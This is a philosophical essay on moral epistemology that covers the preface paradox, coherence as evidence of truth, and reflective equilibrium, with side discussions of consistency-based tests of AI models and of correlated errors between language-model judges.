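The preface paradox shows why a judge who can't locate a mistake would often be unreasonable to withdraw every verdict that could be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* recounts that the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface to a 1952 textbook for the errors in it. A 1982 reprint included three pages of errata. Wilder presumably believed each statement in the book, but also believed that at least one of them was false. These beliefs could not all be true, yet each was reasonable. Makinson (1965), who drew the paradox from Wilder's apology, pointed out that calling each of a person's beliefs rational is different from calling the whole set rational.

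A careful moral judge is in Wilder's position. Suppose the judge has a 99% chance of being right about each of 200 cases, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of being right about all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. The judge should therefore believe each verdict and also that at least one is wrong. Withdrawing all 200 would, on average, discard 198 true verdicts to remove two false ones.

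The philosopher Henry Kyburg had already defended this kind of inconsistency using a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. It seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, although one must win. Kyburg concluded that people who reasonably believe each of two things need not believe both together, so he rejected agglomeration for beliefs, as Williams did for duties. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) accordingly distinguishes a strong inconsistency, in which someone believes a single self-contradictory statement, from a weak one, in which someone's beliefs cannot all be true. On Kyburg's view, Wilder's inconsistency was only of the weak kind.

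This does not excuse a judge who gives contradictory verdicts on the same case. If n beliefs cannot all be true, at most n − 1 of them are, so their probabilities cannot average more than (n − 1)/n. For the 200 verdicts together with the belief that one of them is wrong, the limit is about 99.5%, so every belief can still be well supported. For two contradictory verdicts the limit is 50%, so at least one of them has a probability of 50% or less. It therefore makes sense to tolerate an inconsistency that arises only from hundreds of verdicts taken together, but not one between two verdicts. Intermediate cases are less clear, and *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) proposes criteria for deciding when an inconsistent set of beliefs is reasonable to keep.

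Realists can still treat Wilder's inconsistency as a sign of error, because the book did contain errors. But they shouldn't treat it as a sign that Wilder reasoned badly.

### Testing AI systems without an answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned the realist's inference into a way of testing AI systems on questions that people can't reliably answer. The tester looks for questions whose right answers must be related in a known way and checks whether the model's answers are related in that way. The method assumes that a right answer exists even though nobody knows it. Fluri and colleagues applied it to chess, forecasting and law, but not to moral verdicts.

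In one legal test, researchers trained a small language model to predict whether cases from the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation, then reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction seldom changed. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, but only 7% of the "violation" predictions did. Testing only random changes can therefore miss much of a model's inconsistency.

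In the other legal test, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 suspects and made ten altered versions of each, with a better or worse criminal record. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The inference from inconsistency to error still works here, even though the cases aren't equivalent, because a worse record can't make a suspect a better candidate for bail.

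The inconsistency proves at least one mistake for each of the 78 suspects. That makes at least 78 mistakes among some 17,000 verdicts on original and altered records, or just under half a percent, so the 5% is not an error rate. Fluri and colleagues thought the model probably did well because the records contained so few details that it could apply a simple rule. They noted that such a rule might be consistent and still legally wrong.

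Several later studies used questions with known answers to find out how much error these checks miss. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested AI forecasts of events whose outcomes they could look up. Some kinds of consistency correlated strongly with accuracy and others hardly at all. Adjusting a forecaster's probabilities to remove particular inconsistencies made it more consistent in those respects but did not reliably make it more accurate. They also noted that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

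Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of the same finance questions, with changes such as rewording, translation and reordered options. Answers that changed a lot between versions were wrong about 34% of the time, compared with 6% for highly consistent answers, so inconsistency was a useful warning. But most answers were highly consistent, and they included 60% of all the wrong answers. In 77.7% of these consistent but wrong cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Asking again would not have exposed these mistakes, and asking the other model would often have failed too, because the two models shared many more of them than expected by chance.

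Researchers have begun to test moral verdicts in similar ways. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) describes a test in which models adopt one ethical stance and judge scenarios that differ only slightly. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found that training can make verdicts more consistent without making them better. But contested moral cases have no agreed answers, so researchers cannot repeat the finance study on them and count how many of a judge's mistakes are perfectly consistent.

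## Whether coherent moral beliefs are more likely to be true

Suppose a judge condemns a man for reading his brother's private messages, a neighbour for opening other people's letters and a manager for going through the staff's email. The judge also believes that people have a right to keep their correspondence private. This principle explains the three verdicts, and they lend it some support, so the judge's beliefs are coherent as well as consistent. A realist will want to know whether their coherence makes them more likely to be true.

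Coherence alone can't be enough reason to believe something. As Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality, but that is no reason to believe it. But people rely on coherence when several witnesses tell the same story, and they are often right to do so.

### Lewis's agreeing witnesses

*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a 1946 passage by C. I. Lewis about witnesses who tell the same story. None of them is trustworthy enough to be believed alone. But if they haven't spoken to each other, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence unless the story were true.

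Suppose it is as likely as not that John was at the scene of a crime, and that each witness independently has a 60% chance of being right about it. If one witness says he was there, the probability that he was rises from 50% to 60%. The chance that two witnesses both say so is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if he was there and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if he wasn't, so their agreement raises the probability to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. In general, if n witnesses who are each right with probability r all say he was there, the probability that he was there is rⁿ/(rⁿ + (1 − r)ⁿ).

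| Agreeing witnesses | Independent, right 60% of the time | Independent, right 50% of the time | First is right 60% of the time, the rest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 60% |

Agreement counts as evidence only if the witnesses have some initial credibility and are at least partly independent. Lewis insisted on both conditions. He observed that if independence didn't matter, unreliable witnesses could make their stories more likely to be true by colluding to make them match.

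Agreement among independent witnesses supports what they say only if they have some credibility of their own. Laurence BonJour accepted the need for independence but denied in 1985 that witnesses needed any individual credibility, because he thought enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. But if each witness is no more likely to place John at the scene when he was there than when he wasn't, then the witnesses are also no more likely to agree that he was there when it is true. Michael Huemer proved this for witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different facts.

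Two witnesses' reports are independent if, once we know whether John was there, one report doesn't make the other more likely. Honest witnesses can still be independent in this sense when they agree because both saw John. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann describe two ways that reports can fail to be independent. In their example, one source says a murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The sources may have conferred, or all three may have seen only the jacket, and the second and third may have reported what they inferred from it.

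Agreement is also much weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. Lewis was thinking of detailed stories, which two mistaken witnesses would hardly ever invent separately. Suppose witnesses must name one of 100 equally likely suspects, and that they are right 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of the others at random. If two of them name the same person, the probability that they are right is over 99%, compared with 69% when they can only say yes or no. A moral judge usually chooses between "wrong" and "not wrong", so two judges who are both mistaken about a case must agree.

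### Why more beliefs can be riskier

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a set of beliefs can become more coherent and less likely to be true at the same time. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) quotes their example. A detective believes that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, that he had a motive, and that several witnesses claim to have seen him do it. But another credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this last witness mistook for him.

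The belief about the twin makes the other beliefs fit together, but the larger set is less likely to be entirely true than the original, because the twin might not exist. Any new belief that doesn't follow from the old ones is another chance to be wrong. The same is true when a judge adds a principle about private correspondence to three verdicts.

Merricks replies that this is an odd thing to measure, because somebody who cared only about having no false beliefs should believe almost nothing. We should ask how likely particular beliefs are to be true, and Dunnit is clearly more likely to have done it if he has a twin who accounts for the alibi.

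Luc Bovens and Olsson also found that Klein and Warfield had ignored the evidence that came with the new belief. Suppose that of 1,000 pets, 490 are birds that fly, 490 are other animals that don't, 10 are penguins and 10 are bats. One source says that a pet called Tweety is a bird, and another says that Tweety can't fly. If each source is right 80% of the time, the chance that both reports are true is only about 4%. If a third, equally reliable source says that Tweety is a penguin, the chance that all three reports are true is 14%. The larger set is more probable because the third report adds evidence.

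This helps the detective, who had evidence of a twin. It is less help to a judge who thought of the privacy principle only because it fitted the three verdicts, since the judge consulted no new source.

### The impossibility results

These replies leave open whether the more coherent of two sets of beliefs is always more likely to be true when all else is equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that it is not always more likely, however coherence is measured, even when the beliefs come from independent and somewhat reliable sources.

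There are many measures of coherence. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another divides the probability that all are true by what that probability would be if the claims were independent. The proofs apply to both, and to any other measure that depends only on how probable the claims are, singly and in combination, before anyone reports them.

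Bovens and Hartmann compare sets of three claims. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the prior probabilities that exactly zero, one, two and three of the claims are false. Let x be the chance that a source reports a claim if the claim is false, divided by the chance that the source reports it if the claim is true. After all three reports, the probability that every claim is true is a₀/(a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

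In one example, two sets of three claims, S and T, each have a 10% prior probability of being entirely true. In S, there is a 90% chance that exactly two claims are false. In T, there is a 20% chance that exactly one is false and a 70% chance that all three are.

| Sources are right | Probability that all of S is true | Probability that all of T is true |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 20% | 23% |
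| 90% of the time | 90% | 81% |

Poor sources can easily make two mistakes but are less likely to make three, which favours T. Good sources seldom make more than one mistake, and a single mistake is a danger only in T, which favours S. A measure that ignores the sources must rank S and T the same way in both rows, so the set it ranks higher will be less probable in one of them.

Olsson's proof concerns two witnesses who say the same thing. He fixes the initial probability that they are reliable, lets it change as their reports come in, and varies the prior probability of what they say. On any measure that makes the coherence of their reports depend on that prior probability, there will be cases in which the more coherent reports are less likely to be true. Another of Olsson's examples shows why prior probability matters. Two witnesses who say that a dog died of witchcraft agree perfectly,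 while two witnesses agree only loosely if one blames cancer and the other pneumonia. The dog is still more likely to have died of both diseases than of witchcraft.

Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, rejects several of the assumptions. He notes that two people who each make a statement give us more reason to believe it than one person who makes it twice, although the content is the same. So either coherence depends on more than content, or it doesn't always add support. He also thinks "all else being equal" should require each claim in one set to be as probable beforehand as its counterpart in the other. This would rule out the comparison of S and T, whose claims could have individual probabilities of 40% and 23%. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if philosophers hold enough things equal, they will make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

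Huemer also tries to rescue BonJour by redefining a witness with no credibility. On his definition, such a witness's statement doesn't change the probability that it is true when the other witness fails to back it up. But if the statement raises that probability when the other witness agrees, then, averaged over what the other witness might do, it raises the probability by itself. That is what Lewis meant by initial credibility, so he seems to have been right.

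Other philosophers accept the proofs but think coherence is still a useful sign of truth. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, on almost all established measures, the more coherent set was usually more probable. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin propose a new measure that they find especially good at indicating truth. Bovens and Hartmann themselves suggest calling one set more coherent than another only if it ranks higher however reliable the sources are. On this proposal, neither S nor T is more coherent than the other.

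So it seems reasonable to treat coherence as a fallible sign of truth, provided the sources meet Lewis's two conditions. But even then, we can't work out from coherence alone how probable the beliefs are. Three agreeing witnesses who are each right 51% of the time raise a probability from 50% to 53%, whereas three who are each right 90% of the time raise it to 99.9%. Lewis thought it was enough to know that the initial credibility of our memories was above zero. Olsson replies that we also have to know roughly how high it is.

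### Whether moral intuitions have any credibility

Nobody knows how credible a moral judgment is on its own, and some philosophers think it has no credibility at all. Yet according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, ethics is probably the only field in which coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by coherence, is widely accepted. Many moral philosophers have adopted it under the influence of John Rawls and his method of reflective equilibrium, in which the judge's own considered judgments play the role that witnesses' reports play when we judge testimony by its coherence.

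Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that considered moral judgments have no initial credibility, and that a method can't justify them just by making them coherent. Cloos (2009), in *The Evidential Weight of Considered Moral Judgments*, thinks that most of Brandt's critics have avoided this objection instead of answering it. The objection is hard to answer because we have no separate record of which acts were wrong to check our judgments against, as we do when we check a witness's earlier statements against camera footage.

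R. M. Hare complained that the principles in Rawls's method are rigged to fit our intuitions. This is a worry about independence, because a principle that a judge chose to match certain verdicts cannot corroborate them. Norman Daniels replied that reflective equilibrium also includes background theories, for example about what persons are and what morality does for a society, and that these must have support of their own. Stainer (2018), in *Coherentism in Moral Epistemology*, thinks this is not enough, because the background theories also contain moral intuitions, and proposes giving non-moral, empirical beliefs a larger role.

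Peter Singer gives a reason to think Brandt was right. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005), he argues that if our intuitions are the "biological residue of our evolutionary history", it is unclear why they should carry any weight. Many people would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save the five. Singer suspects that pushing feels worse because our ancestors could kill each other at close quarters but not by pulling a switch, and that difference has no moral importance.

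Singer doesn't apply this suspicion to every moral judgment. He thinks some, such as the judgment that equal interests deserve equal weight, have a more rational basis. Sandberg (2011) and a co-author defend reflective equilibrium partly by examining Singer's own method. It is hard to see how anyone could defend Singer's starting points without relying at some stage on their seeming right. Singer's argument is more effective against particular intuitions than against all of them.

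Michael DePaul concedes more to Brandt. In *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* (1983), he grants that reflective equilibrium can't guarantee true beliefs but argues that no other method leads to rational ones. He may well be right, but a perfectly rational person can still be mistaken. If the only witnesses to a crime are unreliable, it may be rational to listen to them, but that doesn't make them more reliable.

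David Brink, a realist and coherentist, argues that considered judgments have some credibility because people make them when they are informed, calm and impartial. Those conditions remove some common causes of error, such as anger and self-interest, but this helps only if people's moral judgments are roughly accurate once those causes are gone. An astrologer's predictions, for example, can be unreliable even if the astrologer is calm, impartial and fully informed about the planets.

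In *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory* (1996), Sayre-McCord questions Brandt's assumption that a belief can support others only if it already has support. He distinguishes beliefs a person has positive reason to hold from beliefs the person merely has no reason, on balance, to reject. He thinks beliefs of the second kind can support each other, because the value of a whole may depend on how its parts are related, even if the parts have no value separately.

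Sayre-McCord offers this only as an answer to Brandt about justification. He denies that the mere coherence of our moral views gives us reason to think they are true. He suggests that good reasoning tends to move people towards the truth in the long run if their information is accurate, but Brandt doubted that moral intuitions are accurate information. Sayre-McCord also admits that we seem able to explain all our moral views without supposing that any of them are true.

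### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street argues against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced which values people find compelling. For example, almost everyone thinks they have reason to care for their children and to return favours, and ancestors who felt this way probably left more descendants. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in.

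Realists could say that the way selection shaped our values had no relation to moral truth, but then it would be an astonishing coincidence if our values had ended up anywhere near the truth. Alternatively, they could say that selection favoured ancestors who were good at grasping moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who believe they ought to feed their children will tend to raise more of them whether or not the belief is true, so its truth doesn't help explain why selection favoured it.

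If Street is right, moral intuitions fail both of Lewis's conditions. They have little credibility to begin with, and they agree with each other because they share an origin that has nothing to do with their truth. Thinking harder may not help much either because, as Street points out, people assess each of their values using their other values, which natural selection has also influenced.

David Enoch, defending realism, accepts that selection favoured moral beliefs for reasons other than their truth, but suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that help people survive, such as the belief that they ought to feed their children. If survival is good, many of those beliefs will also be true, so evolved beliefs and moral truths would be correlated even though neither explains the other.

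The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth, that survival is good, which natural selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true. Enoch's defenders can reply that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on it at some point. This seems a fair reply to someone who demands a proof without moral premises. However, it shows only how moral intuitions could be credible, not that they are.

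Even if Enoch is right, his argument supports some intuitions better than others. It gives good support to the belief that parents should feed their children, but little to beliefs about whether a man may read his brother's messages. Selection may also have favoured contempt for outsiders, which might have helped a group survive and still be wrong. A realist who accepts Enoch's answer should therefore give some intuitions more initial credibility than others.

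### Which moral agreement is independent

When moral judges agree, we can test whether their judgments are independent by asking whether something they share would have led them to the same verdict even if that verdict were false.

One person's moral beliefs are usually not independent of one another. Suppose a judge condemns the actions of a brother, a neighbour and a manager, and one principle explains all three verdicts. If the judge reached each verdict separately and noticed the principle only later, the verdicts might be partly independent, although the same upbringing and temperament influenced them all. If the judge derived the verdicts from the principle, they add no evidence for it. Asking the judge the same question again also adds little. For the same reason, a majority vote over many runs of one AI model may cancel out random errors, but not a mistake that the model makes on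 most runs.

Agreement between cultures is more promising evidence, especially where the cultures had little contact. But many ancient societies with little contact permitted slavery. The people whose opinions counted in those societies mostly benefited from slavery, so they would probably have approved of it whether or not it was wrong. The later agreement that slavery is wrong is better evidence because it went against many people's interests. It isn't fully independent, though, since abolitionists spread the view from country to country by argument, treaty and sometimes force.

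Street's argument applies to cultures as well, since they all have the same evolutionary history. They also face many of the same practical problems, such as how to get people to keep agreements. If solving those problems well is what makes a moral rule correct, this common cause doesn't weaken agreement between cultures as evidence, because they would be converging on the rule for the same reason that it is correct. A realist who thinks moral truths are independent of such problems can't make this argument. The strongest evidence would come from people who reached the same verdict separately, from different traditions and against their own interests.

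AI models trained on similar text are far from independent. Their developers draw on overlapping collections of human writing, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. In the finance study by Zhang and colleagues, two models from different companies shared many more wrong answers than expected by chance, and there is no obvious reason why their moral mistakes should be more varied. Suppose one model is right about moral cases 60% of the time. A second model repeats the first model's answer in half of all cases, because of their shared training text, and judges the rest independently with the same accuracy. When the two agree, they have a 63% chance of being right, compared with 69% if they were fully independent.

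Developers could train models on the writings of traditions that had little contact, but the models would then be about as independent as the traditions were. Models that reason through a case separately may make different mistakes and still take the same premises from their training text. Their agreement would be stronger evidence for a verdict that most of that text rejects, though someone would still have to check that their developers hadn't trained them to follow similar guidelines.

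## How to remove inconsistencies by reflective equilibrium

A judge who finds a conflict among their moral beliefs has to decide what to change. Moral philosophers usually do this by some form of reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman proposed the basic idea for logic in 1955, that people amend a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. John Rawls had outlined a procedure for ethics in 1951, and he named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In 1979 Norman Daniels recast it as a general way to choose between moral theories.

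The method has many versions. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, list eight choices with two options each, such as whether the method is for one person or a group, which makes 256 combinations. A typical version goes like this:

1. List the judge's moral judgments, and set aside any that the judge made without the relevant facts, while upset, or with something to gain.
2. Propose principles that would explain the remaining judgments.
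3. Work out what the principles imply about each case, and note any conflicts with the judge's own verdicts.
4. Resolve each conflict by changing either the principle or the verdict.
5. Look for arguments for and against the principles, including arguments from background theories about such things as what persons are or how societies work.
6. Return to step 3 after every change, and stop when no conflicts remain.

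A judge who skips step 5 and makes only small changes to the initial judgments can reach a narrow reflective equilibrium. Rawls and Daniels both wanted a wide one, in which the judge has considered every plausible set of principles and the arguments for them. Rawls doubted that anybody could consider them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that he settled for comparing his own theory of justice with a few familiar rivals.

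### The method applied to the brother's messages

Suppose a judge starts with three considered judgments:

- A man who had good reason to fear that his brother was in danger, and read his brother's messages to find out, did not act wrongly.
- A neighbour who opened other people's letters out of curiosity acted wrongly.
- A manager who had heard that somebody on the staff was in danger, and read everyone's email to find out who, acted wrongly.

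The judge proposes the principle that it is always wrong to read people's private correspondence without their permission. This principle explains the verdicts on the neighbour and the manager but contradicts the verdict on the brother.

Before changing anything, the judge should check the facts. Cordes (2024), in *The playing field of empirical facts*, points out that a principle implies a verdict only together with facts about the case, so new facts can create or remove a conflict. If the brother once told the man to look at his phone whenever he was worried, the man had permission and the principle doesn't condemn him.

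If the judge has the facts right, she can keep the principle and give up the verdict on the brother. She then concludes that the man acted wrongly, though perhaps forgivably, and the principle explains all her verdicts.

Alternatively, the judge can keep the verdict and add an exception for readers who have good reason to fear that someone is in danger. But this also excuses the manager, so the judge has to narrow the exception, perhaps to readers who have good reason to fear for the person whose correspondence they read. The manager had no particular reason to fear for most of the staff, so reading all their email was still wrong.

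| Case | Initial verdict | No exceptions | Exception if anyone is in danger | Exception if the owner is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Neighbour | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Manager | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |

The judge can therefore restore consistency either by adopting the principle without exceptions and changing one verdict, or by adopting the narrow exception and keeping all three. A judge can save almost any verdict by adding enough exceptions, so saving all three is not enough reason to prefer the narrow exception.

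A background theory about why privacy matters may help. If privacy matters because it protects people from harm, the exception makes sense, since the man was trying to prevent harm to his brother. If it matters because people should control who knows about their lives, the principle without exceptions fits better, since the brother lost that control however kind the motive was. A judge who values control may still think that danger outweighs it.

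Background theories need support of their own. A judge gains nothing by adding the theory that privacy is only about harm if the judge's sole reason for believing it is that it excuses the man. The judge could test the theory on somebody who secretly reads a stranger's diary and never tells anyone. If that seems wrong even though it harms nobody, privacy is probably not only about harm.

### Which judgments to admit

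Rawls discarded judgments that were hesitant, uninformed, emotional or self-interested. Discarding the hesitant ones can backfire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a weak pull towards equality and liberty. If this person keeps only confident judgments, they lose the ones most likely to improve the rest.

In 1951 Rawls also excluded judgments that people reach by consciously applying a principle, but he later dropped this requirement, as *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007) notes. There is some reason to keep it when testing that principle, since judgments derived from a principle are not evidence for it.

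Filtering doesn't remove every distortion. One study found that the order and wording of cases affected the verdicts of professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Kauppinen and Hirvelä add that judges who discard only the verdicts they themselves consider unreliable will keep those produced by disgust if they don't know that disgust affects their judgment. One could instead require that a judge's ways of forming judgments actually be reliable, but then judges wouldn't always know whether they had followed the method.

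Folke Tersman suggests leaving out judgments on which equally competent people disagree. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, explain that this should make judges less likely to reach radically different conclusions. Tersman admits that more sets of principles will then fit the remaining judgments. In the example, the verdict on the brother is the most likely to be controversial. Without it, the judge would face no conflict, and so would adopt the principle without exceptions and never have to consider whether danger matters.

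### Which belief should give way

Rawls called firm convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, "provisional fixed points". Principles should fit these convictions, but the judge may still revise the convictions. Catherine Elgin presumes in favour of initial judgments, because otherwise a judge could reach a neat system by ignoring whatever counted against it. Michael DePaul gives initial judgments no priority, so that people can undergo a moral conversion.

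Making any judgment completely immune to revision would protect dogmatists. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, imagines someone who would give up any other belief to keep one moral judgment, whatever the evidence. Rawls let judges choose what to revise, so this person can always keep the favourite judgment. Brandt described a stricter rule, on which judges score each belief by how confident they are in it and then keep the total score as high as possible. This rule at least distinguishes firm convictions from hunches, but a dogmatist can still protect the favourite judgment by giving it an enormous score.

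Fanselow's own rule is to keep the belief that contributes most to the coherence of the whole set. For example, a man on a diet believes that he weighs less than 200 pounds, but his scale reads 205. He could restore consistency by denying that 205 is more than 200, but then he would have to give up most of arithmetic. It makes more sense to doubt that he kept to his diet, because little else depends on that belief. Similarly, a judge should keep a moral belief if it connects many other beliefs and helps to answer many questions, however confident the judge is in the beliefs that conflict with it.

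If the judge must give up either the principle or the verdict on the brother's messages, this rule favours keeping the principle, which connects the other two verdicts and also covers diaries and voicemail. But the judge may believe that it is permissible to break down a door to rescue someone inside. That belief supports the verdict on the brother, so the most coherent option may be to keep the verdict and add the exception to the principle.

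The rule requires the dogmatist to take other beliefs into account, but it isn't a complete procedure. Fanselow admits he has no formula for weighing the parts of coherence against each other. General principles also tend to have more connections to other beliefs than verdicts on single cases do, so following the rule will often mean giving up the verdict, even when the verdict is right.

Fanselow doesn't require judges to remove every conflict between duties. If a judge has good reasons to accept the argument from guilt, the most coherent view may be that Sartre's student is in a genuine moral dilemma.

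### A formal model of the method

These choices involve trade-offs that most descriptions of the method leave vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a computer model that gives every combination of commitments and theory a score:

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The commitments are whatever the judge accepts, and the theory is a set of principles. Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when the theory implies more with fewer principles. Faithfulness falls when the judge denies or drops an initial commitment, but not when the judge adds a new one. The weights on these three measures add up to 1.

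The program finds the theory that scores best with the judge's current commitments, then finds the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. The score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always ends.

One set of examples has two rival principles, P and Q, and five other claims, which we can think of as verdicts *a* to *e*. P implies *a*, *b*, *c* and not-*d*, while Q implies *c*, *d*, *e* and not-*b*. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

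| The judge starts with | The judge ends with | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | P, *a*, *b*, *c*, not-*d* | Adds P and not-*d* |
| Q, *a*, *b*, *c* | P, *a*, *b*, *c*, not-*d* | Replaces Q, which contradicted *b* |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | P, *a*, *b*, *c*, not-*d*, or else Q, *c*, *d*, *e*, not-*b* | Drops one verdict and reverses another |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, not-*d*, *e* | P, *a*, *b*, *c*, not-*d* | Drops *e* |

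Only the judge who started with Q had inconsistent commitments. The judge who accepted all five verdicts was already consistent but reversed one of them so that a single principle could cover the rest. The judge in the last row dropped *e* although nothing contradicted it. The model made these changes because its weights favour a simple theory over faithfulness to the starting point.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of runs it reached the highest possible score, and in 75% of those runs the theory implied all the judge's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. The procedure is therefore fairly good at finding high-scoring results, but this doesn't show that the score measures the right things.

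Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium merely reshuffles prejudices. Whether this is true of the model depends on how much weight faithfulness gets, and nobody has settled what that weight should be. The model also treats every commitment as equally firm. It represents only narrow equilibrium, although one can build fixed background theories into its rules of inference.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the method with the training of language models. It likens people's ratings of a model's answers to considered judgments, and a developer's written principles to moral principles. The comparison fails if the developer never revises the principles, because then only the judgments can change. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) adds that optimisation is a search for the best solution to a fixed objective, whereas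 people seeking reflective equilibrium revise their principles. The same caution applies to the formal model, since the program can't revise the weight it gives to faithfulness.

### How the method goes wrong

A judge with bad starting points may keep them. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagine someone whose considered judgments include the judgment that morality requires people to kill at random now and then. This person might follow the method perfectly and still believe it at the end. Yuri Cath replies that a single judgment like this would clash with nearly everything else the person believes, so they would soon drop it unless they held many other bad beliefs.

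That is somewhat reassuring about random killing, but a person's other beliefs often support more ordinary prejudices. Someone who prefers one job candidate out of prejudice, and also believes that they are not prejudiced, may find no conflict among their beliefs. An observer can't detect this failure by checking how well the final beliefs fit together. It is more useful to ask where the initial judgments came from, and whether the judge would reach the same conclusion after starting again without the suspect ones.

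The method can also lead to more than one end point. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the same formal model on thousands of randomly generated problems with seven sentences each. Of 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. From each of the others, a judge could have reached different equilibria depending on how they broke ties. When two judges started from different commitments on the same problem and each had only one possible equilibrium, they reached the same one in 648 of 2,444 cases (27%).

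The share of pairs of judges who could combine their commitments without contradiction rose from 7% to 31%. Some of this rise probably came from judges removing their own contradictions, because Freivogel counted a pair as incompatible if either judge's commitments were inconsistent. In a further test on 30 problems, Freivogel tried every possible starting point. On a typical problem, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only about 22 different equilibria, so the method rules out most combinations of views. But it doesn't rule out any single verdict, because on every problem each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another.

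Conversation may help judges agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly hard to get a simulated community to settle on a few equilibria. Brun and colleagues report that in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's later model, where people treat each other's verdicts as precedents, more communication made agreement more likely. Such agreement is weaker evidence of truth, though, because the verdicts are no longer independent. A single judge can look for other end points by resolving an early conflict the other way and continuing from there.

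Finally, a judge can become consistent by giving up sound judgments. If the man really did nothing wrong in reading his brother's messages, a judge who condemns him to preserve the principle has become more consistent but less accurate. One can detect this by comparing the final verdicts with the initial ones and asking what was wrong with those the judge dropped. "It didn't fit" is a poor answer if the principle was doubtful too. Fanselow proposes that earlier beliefs should still count unless the judge had good reason to give them up, so that nobody can protect a favourite belief by discarding those that conflict with it.

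Exceptions can be as suspicious as deletions. An exception for men who read their brothers' messages on Mondays would preserve the verdict without explaining anything. The exception for danger to the owner is better because the judge can test it on new cases, such as a mother who opens her son's letters from someone who has been threatening him. Kauppinen and Hirvelä note that many versions of the method would even let a judge reach equilibrium by wrongly deciding that there was no conflict.

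### Understanding and justifying a verdict

Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that coherence can at best strengthen support that judgments already have. They also doubt that coherence is necessary, since people can know that bombing harmless civilians is wrong even if they accept a misguided moral theory that permits it. But such people don't understand why the bombing is wrong, and they can't say in a principled way what would have made it permissible.

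Kauppinen and Hirvelä think reflective equilibrium is the best feasible method for reaching this kind of understanding. A judge who has worked through the case of the brother's messages and adopted the narrow exception can explain why the man did nothing wrong. The judge can also say that the man would have acted wrongly if curiosity had been his only motive, or if he had searched a friend's phone for news of his brother.

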